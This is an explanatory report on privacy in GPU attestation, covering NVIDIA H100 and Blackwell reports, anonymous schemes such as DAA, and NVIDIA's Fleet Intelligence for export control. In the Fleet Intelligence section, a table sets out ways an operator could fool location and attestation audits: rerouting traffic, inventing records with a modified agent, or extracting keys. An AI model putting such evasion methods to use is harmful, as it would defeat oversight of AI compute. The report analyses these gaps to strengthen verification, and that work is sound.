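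NVIDIA's (2026) product terms for confidential computing, last modified in September, add "service metadata", "device attestation data" and telemetry from its attestation software to the list, without itemising them. Under these terms, NVIDIA may also collect a GPU's "device unique identity key pair". Read literally, this includes the private key, which should never leave the chip. The wording is more likely careless drafting, since a verifier needs only the public key, but a customer or inspector could reasonably ask NVIDIA to correct it.

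The terms require commercial customers to keep complete records of production use during the subscription and for at least three years afterwards. NVIDIA or an independent auditor may inspect these records, normally no more than once a year. Avoiding the online services would therefore not completely hide a commercial customer's usage from NVIDIA.

The hospital may not mind this. A Chinese operator with an American inspector probably would, because an American company would build a record of the operator's GPUs and when the operator restarts them. A court or government might demand that record. Stored copies of NVIDIA's data can reduce the number of requests.

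### Which program ran

The GPU's report reveals very little about the workload, which protects the operator but limits what an inspector can learn. With the same firmware and settings, an H100's report would show the same versions and measurements whether the GPU was analyzing X-rays for a hospital or training a model that a treaty forbids.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) raises a similar problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. An agent can have valid credentials while running a compromised model, and verifying its hardware isn't enough to govern it.

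A verifier needs measurements of the software above the firmware to identify the workload. The CPU's signed report on the virtual machine supplies the first of these measurements, as in the system that Asad and Grunseid tested. But a virtual machine can load many programs and models after it starts.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) extends the measurements to the software and the model. The CPU's attestation covers the virtual machine's image, the hashes of the program packages it may run, their start-up commands and the storage they can access. The model is downloaded separately. A loader checks the hashes of the weights, settings and tokenizer (which turns text into numbers for the model) against approved values before vLLM, the program that runs the model, may load these files. vLLM also waits until the GPU has passed its own attestation.

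*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) extends attestation to individual answers. Its software signs a hash of the model's weights and a hash of each private input. A third signed statement links the model, the inputs and the fixed instructions to the output. A verifier can confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer without receiving the weights or the inputs.

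These measurements would expose more than the GPU's report does.

| What the software measures | What a verifier could establish | What a reader might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine image | Which operating system and tools started | Known flaws in them, or that two customers use the same image |
| Program packages and start-up commands | Which AI software ran, and with which options | The developer's technical choices, and perhaps the model's name |
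| Weights | Which model file the software loaded | Whether it is a known public model, and when the developer replaced it |
| Training data | Which files the training program read | Use of a dataset of which the reader also has a copy |
| Inputs | That an answer came from a given input | The input itself, if it is easy to guess |

A hash of a private value can reveal the original when there are few possible values, so the claim in *Trusted Model Environment* that such hashes reveal nothing is too strong as a general rule. Suppose a hospital program publishes the SHA-256 hash of a patient's date of birth. A century has about 36,525 days, so an ordinary laptop can hash every date in under a second and find the match. Mixing a secret random number into each hash prevents this.

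Nobody can guess a private model's billions of weights, so their hash does not reveal them. But anyone can hash the well-known public models and look for a match. Even the name of a program can be sensitive. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a blood pressure monitor, whose attestation may reveal something about the person using it.

A program's hash, like a firmware hash, is useful to an inspector only if someone trustworthy has examined the code behind it. NVIDIA acknowledges that source review, outside audits or reproducible builds may still be necessary when the stakes are high, especially for code that handles customers' data. Someone other than the developer must then still see the developer's secrets, even though the report does not disclose them.

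Hashes work better for approving software than for banning it. If a treaty lists approved programs and models, any change to one produces a hash that isn't on the list, so the check fails. If it lists forbidden models, an operator can evade the list with a trivial change, such as swapping two neurons in a layer along with all their connections. The model would give essentially the same answers, but its hash would be different. Adding a single space to a forbidden dataset would also change its hash.

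*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis, which could deal with workloads that no list covers. The analysis would include checking the code and finding the model and data in memory, which the paper considers an unsolved research problem when the operator may have disguised them. Ansari cites an assessment by Heim and colleagues that detailed workload verification wasn't yet possible without directly observing a customer's code or data. The two systems from 2026 have since shown how to do much of this verification for a finished model whose owner cooperates. An inspector would need to do the same for training runs on thousands of GPUs whose operator may be trying to hide something.

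## How to verify the same facts while disclosing less

An operator can already prevent much of this disclosure with NVIDIA's own software. But hiding a GPU's identity from the verifier itself requires a trusted third party, a new kind of signature in the GPU, or a mathematical proof about the GPU's report.

### Keeping the checks on site

An operator that uses a local verifier doesn't have to send its GPUs' reports to NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide*, one setting selects the local verifier, and others make it read RIM files from a local disk and send revocation queries to an address the user chooses.

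RIM files are easy to store, so the operator can hide which firmware versions it uses by downloading every file on NVIDIA's public list. NVIDIA's service doesn't specify how long a copy stays current, and the IETF wiki notes that each client therefore has to apply its own rule.

Revocation answers go out of date faster, after one day in NVIDIA's example. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 GPUs every hour. If it asks NVIDIA about each GPU's identity certificate at every check, it sends 24,000 requests a day, and their timing shows when it runs its checks. If it fetches all the answers once a day at 3 a.m., it sends 1,000 requests a day whatever the GPUs are doing. NVIDIA still learns which GPUs the operator has, but not when it checks them.

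Using a stored answer weakens security because the verifier might accept a GPU for up to a day after NVIDIA revokes it. The stored answer also can't contain a nonce that the verifier chose later, so the verifier has to rely on the answer's dates and an accurate clock.

Trust Outpost, NVIDIA's system for storing this data on site, comes as a ready-made software container with a source code bundle, according to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*. A cloud company could run a shared store for all its customers, and NVIDIA would then see the company's requests instead of each customer's. Under NVIDIA's terms, the company must publish how often it stores new copies, tell customers promptly about revocations, and not block them from querying NVIDIA directly. These rules protect customers from an operator that is reluctant to disclose a revoked GPU.

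### Passing on only the verdict

Whoever runs a local verifier sees all the evidence, but the relying party can receive less. A signed result can still disclose details such as the identifiers and version numbers in Intel's sample, which can't be deleted without invalidating Intel's signature.

NVIDIA's own format is easier to divide, because each GPU's findings are in a separate token. An operator could show the hospital only the overall token, with its single pass-or-fail result. If the hospital later had doubts about one GPU, the operator could release that GPU's token, and the hospital could check it against the hash in the overall token. The findings include the nonce, so the hashes change with every check and can't be used to recognize a GPU from one check to the next.

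*Proof of Cloud* (2025), a proposal for proving where a virtual machine runs, discusses disclosing even less. The certificates of a cloud machine's virtual TPM often reveal the machine's region and availability zone. Software inside the virtual machine could check the certificates and release only a yes or no.

The less a verdict contains, the more the relying party depends on whoever produced it. With only a pass, the hospital can't apply its own minimum driver version, and an inspector can't tell whether two passes came from the same GPU. The inspector would need a fuller statement, such as that 10,000 different H100s answered a given nonce, all with an acceptable driver and debugging off. The verifier that signs this statement sees every identifier, so the host must trust it to keep them secret, and the inspector must trust it to count honestly.

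### The privacy certificate authority

The designers of the TPM faced a similar problem. Each TPM has a permanent endorsement key, much like a GPU's device identity key. If it used that key with every verifier, the verifiers could link all its owner's transactions. Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, describes the first solution, a privacy certificate authority:

1. The TPM generates a new attestation key.
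2. It sends the public half to the authority and uses its endorsement key to prove that the request comes from a genuine TPM.
3. The authority finds the endorsement key on its list of valid TPMs and issues a certificate for the new key. The certificate doesn't identify the TPM.
4. The TPM signs its report with the new key and shows the verifier this certificate.

A TPM can use a different key for each transaction. In *Trusted Computing in Mobile Action*, Kuntze and Schmidt describe a phone that obtains a list of certified keys, uses each once, and uses the last to request a new list.

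Revocation stays simple because the authority can remove an endorsement key from its list. It can also refuse a TPM that makes suspiciously many requests, which may mean that someone has copied the TPM's key.

The weakness is that the authority's records link each new key to a permanent one. If the authority colludes with a verifier, or someone leaks the records, the verifier can identify every TPM it has dealt with. Camenisch adds that the authority must be available for every transaction, yet as secure as an authority that normally works offline. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking large numbers of small devices, still describes using such an authority as the way a TPM obtains its attestation key.

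A similar authority for H100s could check a GPU's usual five certificates and issue a new one for its attestation key. But if the H100 derives its attestation key in the usual way, the key stays the same until the firmware changes. The hospital and the bank in the earlier example would see the same public key and could still match their lists. To prevent this, the GPU would need to create a new key for each customer.

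### Direct anonymous attestation

A crude way to make GPUs indistinguishable is to put the same private key in all of them. Anyone who extracted the key from one GPU could then impersonate any number of others, and no verifier could detect the impersonation.

*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) introduced a scheme, DAA, in which each device has its own secret but its signatures show only that it belongs to a group. The Trusted Computing Group adopted DAA for TPM version 1.2.

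DAA relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Camenisch begins with a simple example from Schnorr. Suppose a device must prove that it knows the secret *x* in *y* = *g*^*x*, where *g* and *y* are public. Let *g* = 2 and *x* = 3, and keep only remainders after division by 23, so *y* = 8. The powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so exponents that differ by a multiple of 11 give the same result.

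1. The device picks a random number, say *r* = 5, and sends *t* = 2⁵ mod 23 = 9.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say *c* = 4.
3. The device sends *s* = *r* − *cx* = 5 − 12 = −7, which is 4 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that *g*^*s* × *y*^*c* = *t*. Here 2⁴ × 8⁴ mod 23 = 9, as required.

A cheater who doesn't know *x* can prepare an answer only by guessing the challenge in advance. The verifier doesn't learn *x*, because the random *r* masks it. To turn the exchange into a signature, the device computes the challenge itself, as a hash of *t* and the message.

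Here is how the full scheme might work on a GPU. The device joins the group once and can then sign many times.

To join the scheme, the GPU picks a random secret *f* and sends the issuer, perhaps NVIDIA, a commitment to *f*, which is a number that fixes the secret without revealing it. The GPU also uses its permanent key to prove that the commitment came from a genuine GPU. The issuer checks that the secret isn't one already known to have leaked, and then signs the commitment. This gives the GPU a credential, which is a signature on *f* from an issuer that has never seen *f*.

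To request a signature, the verifier sends a nonce and, if it wants to recognise repeat visits, a text label called a basename. The GPU and the server's software disguise the credential with fresh random numbers so that it looks different every time. The GPU computes a pseudonym from *f* and the basename. They then jointly produce a zero-knowledge proof that they hold a valid credential for some secret and that the pseudonym was computed from the same secret.

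The verifier checks the proof with the issuer's public key, confirms that the pseudonym uses the right basename, and compares the pseudonym with those derived from any leaked secrets.

In Camenisch's version, the pseudonym *N* comes from two formulas:

ζ = H(1 ‖ basename)^((Γ−1)/ρ) mod Γ

*N* = ζ^*f* mod Γ

Γ and ρ are public prime numbers, and ρ divides Γ − 1. The first formula turns the basename into a number ζ, and the second combines ζ with the secret. The same GPU and basename always give the same pseudonym *N*, so a verifier can compare pseudonyms to detect a repeat. *Trollthrottle* (2020) uses this method to limit anonymous comments on websites. If nobody needs to link signatures, the device can use a random base instead. *simTPM* (2019) describes this option for a TPM inside a phone's SIM card.

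### Counting 10,000 GPUs without serial numbers

Suppose that Γ = 23 and ρ = 11 again, and that the first inspector's basename gives ζ = 2 and the second's gives ζ = 3.

| GPU | Secret *f* | Pseudonym for the first inspector, 2^*f* mod 23 | Pseudonym for the second inspector, 3^*f* mod 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| C | 7 | 13 | 2 |

If GPU A signs for the first inspector a hundred times, the pseudonym is 8 every time, and the inspector still counts three GPUs. The second inspector's list has no numbers in common with the first inspector's. Anyone could work out secrets this small, but Camenisch suggests a Γ of 1,632 bits and secrets of 208 bits. At that size, matching two lists would require solving a problem that nobody knows a practical way to solve on ordinary computers. *Scrappy* (2023) includes among DAA's defining properties that it is computationally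 hard to tell whether signatures for two different verifiers came from the same signer.

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 GPUs that support DAA. The inspector announces a basename for this inspection, each GPU signs the inspector's nonce, and the inspector counts the distinct pseudonyms. An operator with only 9,900 GPUs might have 100 of them sign twice, but the inspector would still count 9,900. The inspector learns no serial numbers. A second inspector with another basename would also count 10,000, but the two couldn't work out which entries on their lists belonged to the same GPU.

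The amount of data is manageable. With Camenisch's parameters, a signature is about 1.2 kilobytes, so the whole cluster would produce about 12 megabytes. Enrolment is more awkward, because the security proof holds only if the issuer enrols a small number of devices at once, for example 20 to 30. At 25 devices per batch, enrolling the cluster would take 400 batches.

The choice of basename decides what the inspectors can link:

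- If both inspectors use the same basename, their lists will match exactly. The operator should therefore keep a record of basenames and refuse one that another inspector has used.
- If an inspector uses a new basename every month, each count will be sound, but the inspector won't know whether the same GPUs were there the month before.
- If the operator can use random bases, a single GPU can pose as 10,000. An inspector who wants a count must insist on a basename.

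DAA hides the signing key but not the contents of the report, so a rare combination of firmware versions could still identify a GPU.

### What anonymity costs

Suppose an operator extracts the secret and credential from one GPU, smuggles the GPU abroad, and has an ordinary computer answer in its place. With a fixed basename, the stolen secret produces only one pseudonym, so the inspector's count is wrong by one. The same secret could stand in for any number of GPUs if the bases were random. A leak of the issuer's signing key would be much worse, because an attacker could create credentials for any number of invented GPUs, each with its own pseudonym.

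Camenisch describes a way to limit overuse while keeping more privacy. The device identifies itself under a long-lasting basename to a service that checks how often it has appeared. The service then gives it a one-time credential, which the device uses elsewhere with a random base. A hospital could accept such a credential without being able to recognise the GPU later.

Revocation becomes harder. If someone publishes an extracted secret, verifiers can compute its pseudonym and reject signatures that carry it. With a fixed basename, checking a cluster against 50 leaked secrets takes 50 calculations. With random bases, it takes 50 per signature, or 500,000 for 10,000 GPUs. But if the thief keeps the secret private, verifiers have nothing to compare signatures against. In the basic scheme, NVIDIA couldn't put a particular GPU on hold, as it did with GPU-3 in the earlier example, because it wouldn't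 know which signatures came from that GPU. An expiry date in the credential would at least force each GPU to rejoin periodically.

An export-control authority needs to track individual GPUs, but Brickell and colleagues designed DAA so that nobody can later reveal which device made a signature. The authority could work around this by having each GPU sign under the authority's own permanent basename at the time of sale, and recording the pseudonym beside the buyer's name. The pseudonym would then serve as a serial number for the authority alone. The authority could do this for GPUs already sold only with the buyers' cooperation.

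Credentials can also include facts such as the GPU model or the country of its export licence, and the device can reveal some and hide the rest. Camenisch also allows for an encrypted identity that only a chosen third party can open. Like the privacy certificate authority, this party could identify devices, but it would be needed only in a dispute.

Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008) showed in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* that corrupt administrators could violate users' privacy under the original scheme. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019) reports that experts no longer consider the version in TPM 1.2 secure. A large quantum computer could also solve the mathematical problems that the scheme relies on, and *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) mentions newer lattice-based schemes meant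 to resist such an attack. A GPU maker should therefore start from a later design, although no design would preserve anonymity against a manufacturer that kept a copy of *f*.

### Proving a property instead of a version

An operator may be willing to identify its GPUs but not their exact firmware versions. In property-based attestation, the device proves that its firmware has some property, such as having no known serious flaw, without revealing the version. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) traces the idea to 2004 and describes two older designs. In one, a trusted party inspects each version and certifies the property. In the other, the two sides agree on a public list of acceptable versions, and the device proves that its version is on the list.

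Suppose the list has 20 driver versions and someone finds a flaw in one of them. With ordinary reports, an inspector can look up the affected GPUs. With property-based attestation, the inspector has to remove that version from the list and ask all 10,000 GPUs for new proofs. The GPUs that fail are the affected ones.

An inspector who may change the list at will can use the same procedure to find out exactly which version each GPU runs. The inspector can list only half of the versions, see which GPUs pass, and then halve the remaining candidates for each GPU in the same way. Five rounds are enough to identify one version out of 20. The host should therefore insist on rules for changing the list.

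Both designs also need someone to inspect the firmware, which is difficult when it is closed-source. Imamura proposes running automated audits inside attested hardware, where the developer's source code stays secret. The verifier would receive two signed statements: that source code with a given hash produced certain audit results, and that the same source code produced a program with a given measurement. If that measurement matches the one in the device's report, the verifier knows that the audit results apply to the running program.

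Imamura's prototype of the audit half runs Bandit, a tool that searches for common security mistakes, on a Python script inside an Intel SGX enclave. Auditing GPU firmware would be a much bigger task. A developer could also run many audits and show only the favourable results, so Imamura recommends that the relying party specify the audits in advance.

The method depends on the hardware that runs the audit. Imamura cites an attack that extracts attestation keys from current processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, and so recommends a neutral host for the audit machine. If NVIDIA's firmware needed an AI-based audit on a GPU, the audit would probably run on an NVIDIA GPU, and an inspector who distrusted NVIDIA would have to rely on NVIDIA's keys to believe the results. A simpler audit on a CPU would avoid this problem.

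### Zero-knowledge proofs about an ordinary report

An operator could prove facts about an ordinary H100 report while keeping the report itself on the server. The server's software would prove that it holds a report that has a valid certificate chain to NVIDIA's root key, contains the inspector's nonce, and shows that debugging is off and the firmware is from an approved set. This approach would not require building anonymity into the GPU.

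A Merkle tree makes it efficient to prove that a value belongs to the approved set. Someone hashes the approved values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, is left. With 1,024 approved values, this takes 10 rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The prover needs only the value and 10 other hashes, which together reproduce the published root. An ordinary Merkle proof reveals the value, but a zero-knowledge version hides it.

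*Proof of Cloud* proposes having a virtual machine prove that its certificate chain leads to one of several approved cloud providers, without disclosing the chain or the region in it. The paper does not specify a proof system. According to the paper, the computation should fit in the virtual machine's memory, and the main obstacle is persuading cloud providers to publish the necessary lists.

It is uncertain how much computation a zero-knowledge proof of a GPU report would need. Imamura argues that such proofs are impractical for large tasks, such as compiling software or auditing it with AI, because the computation grows with the complexity of the statement. Running the same task in attested hardware adds only a roughly constant factor, but requires trusting the hardware. Checking one GPU report is a far smaller task, so the objection is weaker here. But the proof would still have to cover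 several signatures and up to 64 measurement records, and neither Imamura nor *Proof of Cloud* gives timings for a comparable proof. Someone would need to measure this before promising hourly proofs for 10,000 GPUs.

Buyers should also be careful with the term "zero-knowledge". Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the cryptocurrency industry often use it to mean "succinct". A succinct proof is short, but it doesn't necessarily hide anything.

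This approach handles revocation better than DAA does. The operator can use NVIDIA's signed revocation answer as another hidden input and prove that the status was "good" and that the answer was still current. NVIDIA would see the revocation query, but the inspector wouldn't learn which GPU it concerned.

Counting GPUs is harder, because if a proof completely hides which GPU it describes, an operator can make 10,000 proofs about the same one. The software could add a pseudonym, such as a hash of the GPU's public identity key and the inspector's basename. But NVIDIA presumably has a record of those public keys, and so does anyone who has collected GPU certificates. Either could compute the pseudonyms and match them to GPUs. DAA avoids this because its pseudonyms depend on a secret held only in the device.

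### What current GPUs support

Only the first two options are available for NVIDIA's GPUs today.

| Option | Available for the H100 and B200? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Local verifier with stored data | Yes | Nothing, though Trust Outpost requires an agreement with NVIDIA |
| Verdict without the evidence | Yes | Software that issues one verdict for a whole cluster |
| Privacy certificate authority | No documented service | An authority that both sides accept, and a new key for each customer |
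| DAA | No documented support | A new signing function in the GPU, and an issuer |
| Hidden firmware version, or an attested audit | No documented support | Agreed lists, or NVIDIA's consent to audit its source code |
| Zero-knowledge proof about a report | No documented product | Proof software and measured costs, but no change to the GPU |

Servers may offer a partial substitute, because many contain a TPM and some TPMs support DAA. An inspector could then count 1,250 eight-GPU servers without learning the TPMs' identities. But each TPM would sign a record of its server's start-up, so the inspector would still need other evidence about the GPUs inside.

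Standards work on DAA has also stalled. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026) adds a DAA issuer to the usual roles of attester, verifier and relying party. The draft reached its IETF working group's final round of comments but expired in September 2026.

The most practical choice for a near-term inspection is probably an on-site verifier that runs software both sides have examined and uses stored NVIDIA data. It could read every GPU's identifier, report only the number of GPUs and whether they met the agreed policy, and then delete the identifiers. The host would have to make sure the inspector couldn't take the identifiers away, and the inspector would have to make sure the host couldn't alter the count.

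## NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence: attestation used for export control

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service for data centers, is the one large deployment where GPU attestation serves a government's purpose. NVIDIA collects and stores each GPU's serial number and the public IP address of its server, along with much other data. Operators can use these records to show US export officials which GPUs they have and where they are.

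### From an option to a requirement

NVIDIA first described the service in December 2025, after Reuters reported that the company had built software to locate its chips. According to the report, carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), NVIDIA had demonstrated the feature privately and would offer it to customers as an optional install. NVIDIA's blog post also called the service opt-in, but it discussed power use, overheating and faults and didn't mention smuggling.

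The service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. A US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. It targets companies that can't legally buy advanced chips but rent them over the internet. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* describes it as a licence requirement for shipping advanced AI chips to any data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to such companies. Martin reports that the rule also requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal.

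On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. It also promised to apply the remote-access rule worldwide and to continue checking customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg, which described this as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came a day before the company's chief executive was due to face Congress over reports that its most advanced chips had reached China.

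NVIDIA has not announced a start date, a list of the GPU models covered, or a penalty for operators that refuse (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. The company gives no total for comparison, but 100,000 would be 5–7% of the 1.5 to 2 million H100s in the 2024 shipment estimate cited earlier, so the tool probably covers a small share of the GPUs in use.

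### What the software does

The operator installs a program called an agent on each GPU server. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code under an open licence, and the description that NVIDIA (2026) provides with the code says that the agent only reads data and doesn't change the system. With the default settings in NVIDIA's *Configuration*, it works like this:

1. The operator enrols the server with a token from NVIDIA.
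2. The agent reads data from the GPUs and the server, and sends them to NVIDIA every minute.
3. Once a day, the agent asks each GPU for a signed report.
4. NVIDIA's attestation service, NRAS, compares the report with the reference values and passes the verdict to Fleet Intelligence.
5. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can download an inventory, which it could give to an auditor.

Attestation in step 3 works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, according to NVIDIA's May announcement. NVIDIA's *DEB Installation*, a guide to installing the agent on Linux, limits attestation to systems that are not in confidential computing mode.

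An H100 can sign reports for other tools, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't use this ability. For Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA receives only what the agent reads from the server, which the operator controls. A dishonest operator could modify the agent to send invented serial numbers, and NVIDIA would have no GPU signature to check them against. NVIDIA hasn't said how many of the 100,000 GPUs are Hoppers.

The limit also puts two uses of attestation in conflict. If the hospital from the earlier examples rents a Blackwell GPU in confidential computing mode, it can get a signed report from the GPU. But according to NVIDIA's documentation, Fleet Intelligence can't attest the same GPU while that mode is on, so the export authority would have to rely on unsigned data.

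### Estimating location from delay

A GPU's signature shows which GPU answered, but not where it is. Proposals for verifying location therefore add a time limit. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the GPU a message and measures how long the authenticated answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which sets a maximum distance:

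*d* ≤ *c* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

Here *T* is the time from question to answer, *p* is the least time the GPU needs to produce its signature, and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways.

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur receives an answer after 5 milliseconds, and signing takes at least 1 millisecond. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the GPU is within 300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km. A round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the GPU can't be there. Each millisecond of signing time that the verifier can't account for adds 150 km to the limit.

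A slow answer proves much less. If it takes 60 milliseconds, the GPU may be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. An operator can always add delay but can't remove it, so the method can confirm that a GPU is near a server, but not that it has left.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes delay-based schemes as the most promising way to verify location and recommends combining them with other measures. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and NVIDIA could add the feature with a firmware update.

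The published accuracy figures are for the method in general. Voltgrid News gives about 20 miles at best, citing Tech Times, which cited Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports mandatory location checks, gives about 50 miles. Light travels 20 miles and back in only 0.2 milliseconds, so small timing errors matter. Either accuracy would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two neighbouring data centers. An NVIDIA official told Reuters, less precisely, that the company's software would locate chips about as well as other internet-based services do.

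It is unclear how much the current tool relies on delay. The 2025 Reuters report describes timing the communication with NVIDIA's servers, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also says that the tool uses delay. But NVIDIA's list of the data that the agent collects doesn't include a delay measurement, though NVIDIA's servers could measure the delay themselves. The list does include the monitored server's public IP address, which gives a rough location. The dashboard also groups servers into "compute zones" by location, but NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* shows that the operator assigns servers to these zones, so they show only where the operator claims the servers are.

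The difference between an IP address and a measured delay matters if someone is cheating. The table shows what an auditor would see if an operator in Malaysia secretly shipped 100 GPUs to Shenzhen.

| What the operator does | Public IP address | Attestation | Timed answer to a server in Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops reporting on the GPUs | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Sends the reports through a computer in Malaysia | Can appear Malaysian | Passes | Too slow to confirm the location |
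| Uses a modified agent to invent records for Hopper GPUs | Malaysian | Not available | No signed answer to time |
| Extracts the GPUs' keys and uses them on a computer in Malaysia | Malaysian | Passes | Passes |

The second trick needs little skill, because the agent has a setting for sending its traffic through another computer, which honest operators also use to get through company firewalls. An auditor with only the IP address and the attestation result could miss the shipment.

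The last trick also defeats the timing check. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying GPUs by small physical differences between them instead of by stored keys. The prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

In the simplest form of smuggling, the GPUs just stop reporting, so the auditor has to find out why any GPU has stopped. It may instead be broken or in storage, and an operator can remove a server from the service with a single command. NVIDIA could compare the missing GPUs' serial numbers with its repair records and send someone to the site.

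Location also can't show whether an operator is complying with the remote-access rule, because a GPU in Kuala Lumpur is in the same place whether a Malaysian university or a company in Shenzhen is renting it. To check compliance, an auditor would need customer records and identity checks, which Fleet Intelligence doesn't collect.

### What the agent collects

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists every item the agent sends and gives a reason for each. The first 45 items describe the server and its GPUs, and a long list of repeated measurements follows. By a strict count, eight of the 45 help establish a GPU's identity or firmware, and one helps locate the GPU.

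| Item | NVIDIA's stated reason | Use in an export audit |
|---|---|---|
| GPU serial number | Warranty, returns and inventory | Identity |
| GPU's unique identifier (UUID) | Linking measurements to a GPU and tracking its health and life cycle | Identity |
| Board ID | Debugging, warranty tracking and hardware differences | Identity |
| Product name | Expected performance, scheduling and capacity planning | Identity, and which export rules apply |
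| GPU manufacturer | Compatibility with drivers and software | Identity |
| GPU architecture | Supported features and performance | Identity |
| Driver version | Compatibility and mismatches that cause failures | Firmware |
| VBIOS version | Known firmware problems and necessary updates | Firmware |
| Public IP address | Tracing external access, auditing and checking the internet connection | Location |

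Export control is not among these reasons. Several of the items are unnecessary on a Blackwell GPU because the signed report already contains them, but on a Hopper GPU they are all that an auditor gets from this tool.

The other 36 items and the repeated measurements help with running a data center.

| Data | NVIDIA's stated reasons |
|---|---|
| Operating system, kernel, container software, CUDA and agent versions | Compatibility, troubleshooting and security |
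| Host name, two identifiers for the server, and time of last start | Matching data to a server, managing assets and noticing frequent restarts |
| CPU type, maker, architecture and cores; server memory | Scheduling, performance and compatibility |
| GPU memory capacity, bus position and device number | Scheduling, locating faults and referring to GPUs consistently |
| Disk names, models, serial numbers, layout, size and space used | Storage faults, inventory and capacity |
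| Private IP address; names and addresses of network connections | Linking data to a server, debugging and mapping the network |
| GPU utilization, memory in use and activity of its arithmetic units | Capacity planning and performance tuning |
| Traffic over PCIe and NVLink | Finding bottlenecks and imbalances |
| Power, energy, temperature and clock speeds | Cooling, power limits, costs and unexpected slowdowns |
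| Memory, driver and connection errors | Finding hardware that is failing |

The list includes the time of the last start, which NVIDIA's signed GPU claims lack. But the server's own software reports this time, so a dishonest operator could change it.

These measurements reveal far more about an operator's business than an attestation report does. By default, the agent sends them every minute and NVIDIA's service keeps them for 365 days. From that record, an analyst could probably tell a long training run, with its steady computation and heavy NVLink traffic, from a chatbot that is busy during the day and quiet at night. The measurements also show which number formats the GPU uses, which could reveal some of a developer's technical choices.

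Utilization figures like these could contribute to the compute accounting that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes, but they would be weak evidence because the GPU doesn't sign them. An operator who shared them would reveal confidential information that an inspector would have little reason to believe.

Operators can reduce what they send. NVIDIA's configuration guide describes separate switches for the repeated measurements, the machine information and attestation, and operators can also turn off individual groups of measurements. An operator on Blackwell could send only its attestation results and the few items that an audit needs. But NVIDIA hasn't said which settings neoclouds must leave on. To limit disclosure to what export control requires, NVIDIA could publish a reduced configuration.

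### The dispute over tracking and kill switches

US lawmakers began pressing for location checks before NVIDIA announced its software. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of eight introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives. According to Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would require makers of AI chips to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them. Its sponsors argue that export controls are failing because restricted chips still reach China, and Reuters and other news organisations have documented such cases.

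NVIDIA has publicly objected to mechanisms that could disable a chip or give someone secret access to it. In August 2025 it argued that such kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," the company wrote. It says Fleet Intelligence contains neither, because the agent can't change a GPU's settings and anyone can inspect the source code.

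The bill's supporters say they agree on kill switches. The Center for AI Safety points out that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as kill switches or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside a permitted area). It also argues that timing a signal isn't a backdoor, because a backdoor gives hidden access and this check would be documented.

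That argument is sound for a check that only measures how long an answer takes. But the open-source agent is a small part of the software on a GPU server. Reading its code can show what the agent sends, but not what NVIDIA's closed GPU firmware can do. The company's statement that its GPUs have no kill switch may well be true, but Fleet Intelligence gives outsiders no new way to check it.

This matters most in China. In July 2025 the country's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA's location feature drew further scrutiny in Beijing, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) reports. NVIDIA's announcement of the new requirement makes no exception for Chinese neoclouds that bought their GPUs legally. If the requirement applies to them, they would have to regularly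 send data about their servers to an American company. A Chinese official could reasonably object to this even after confirming that the agent contains no backdoor.

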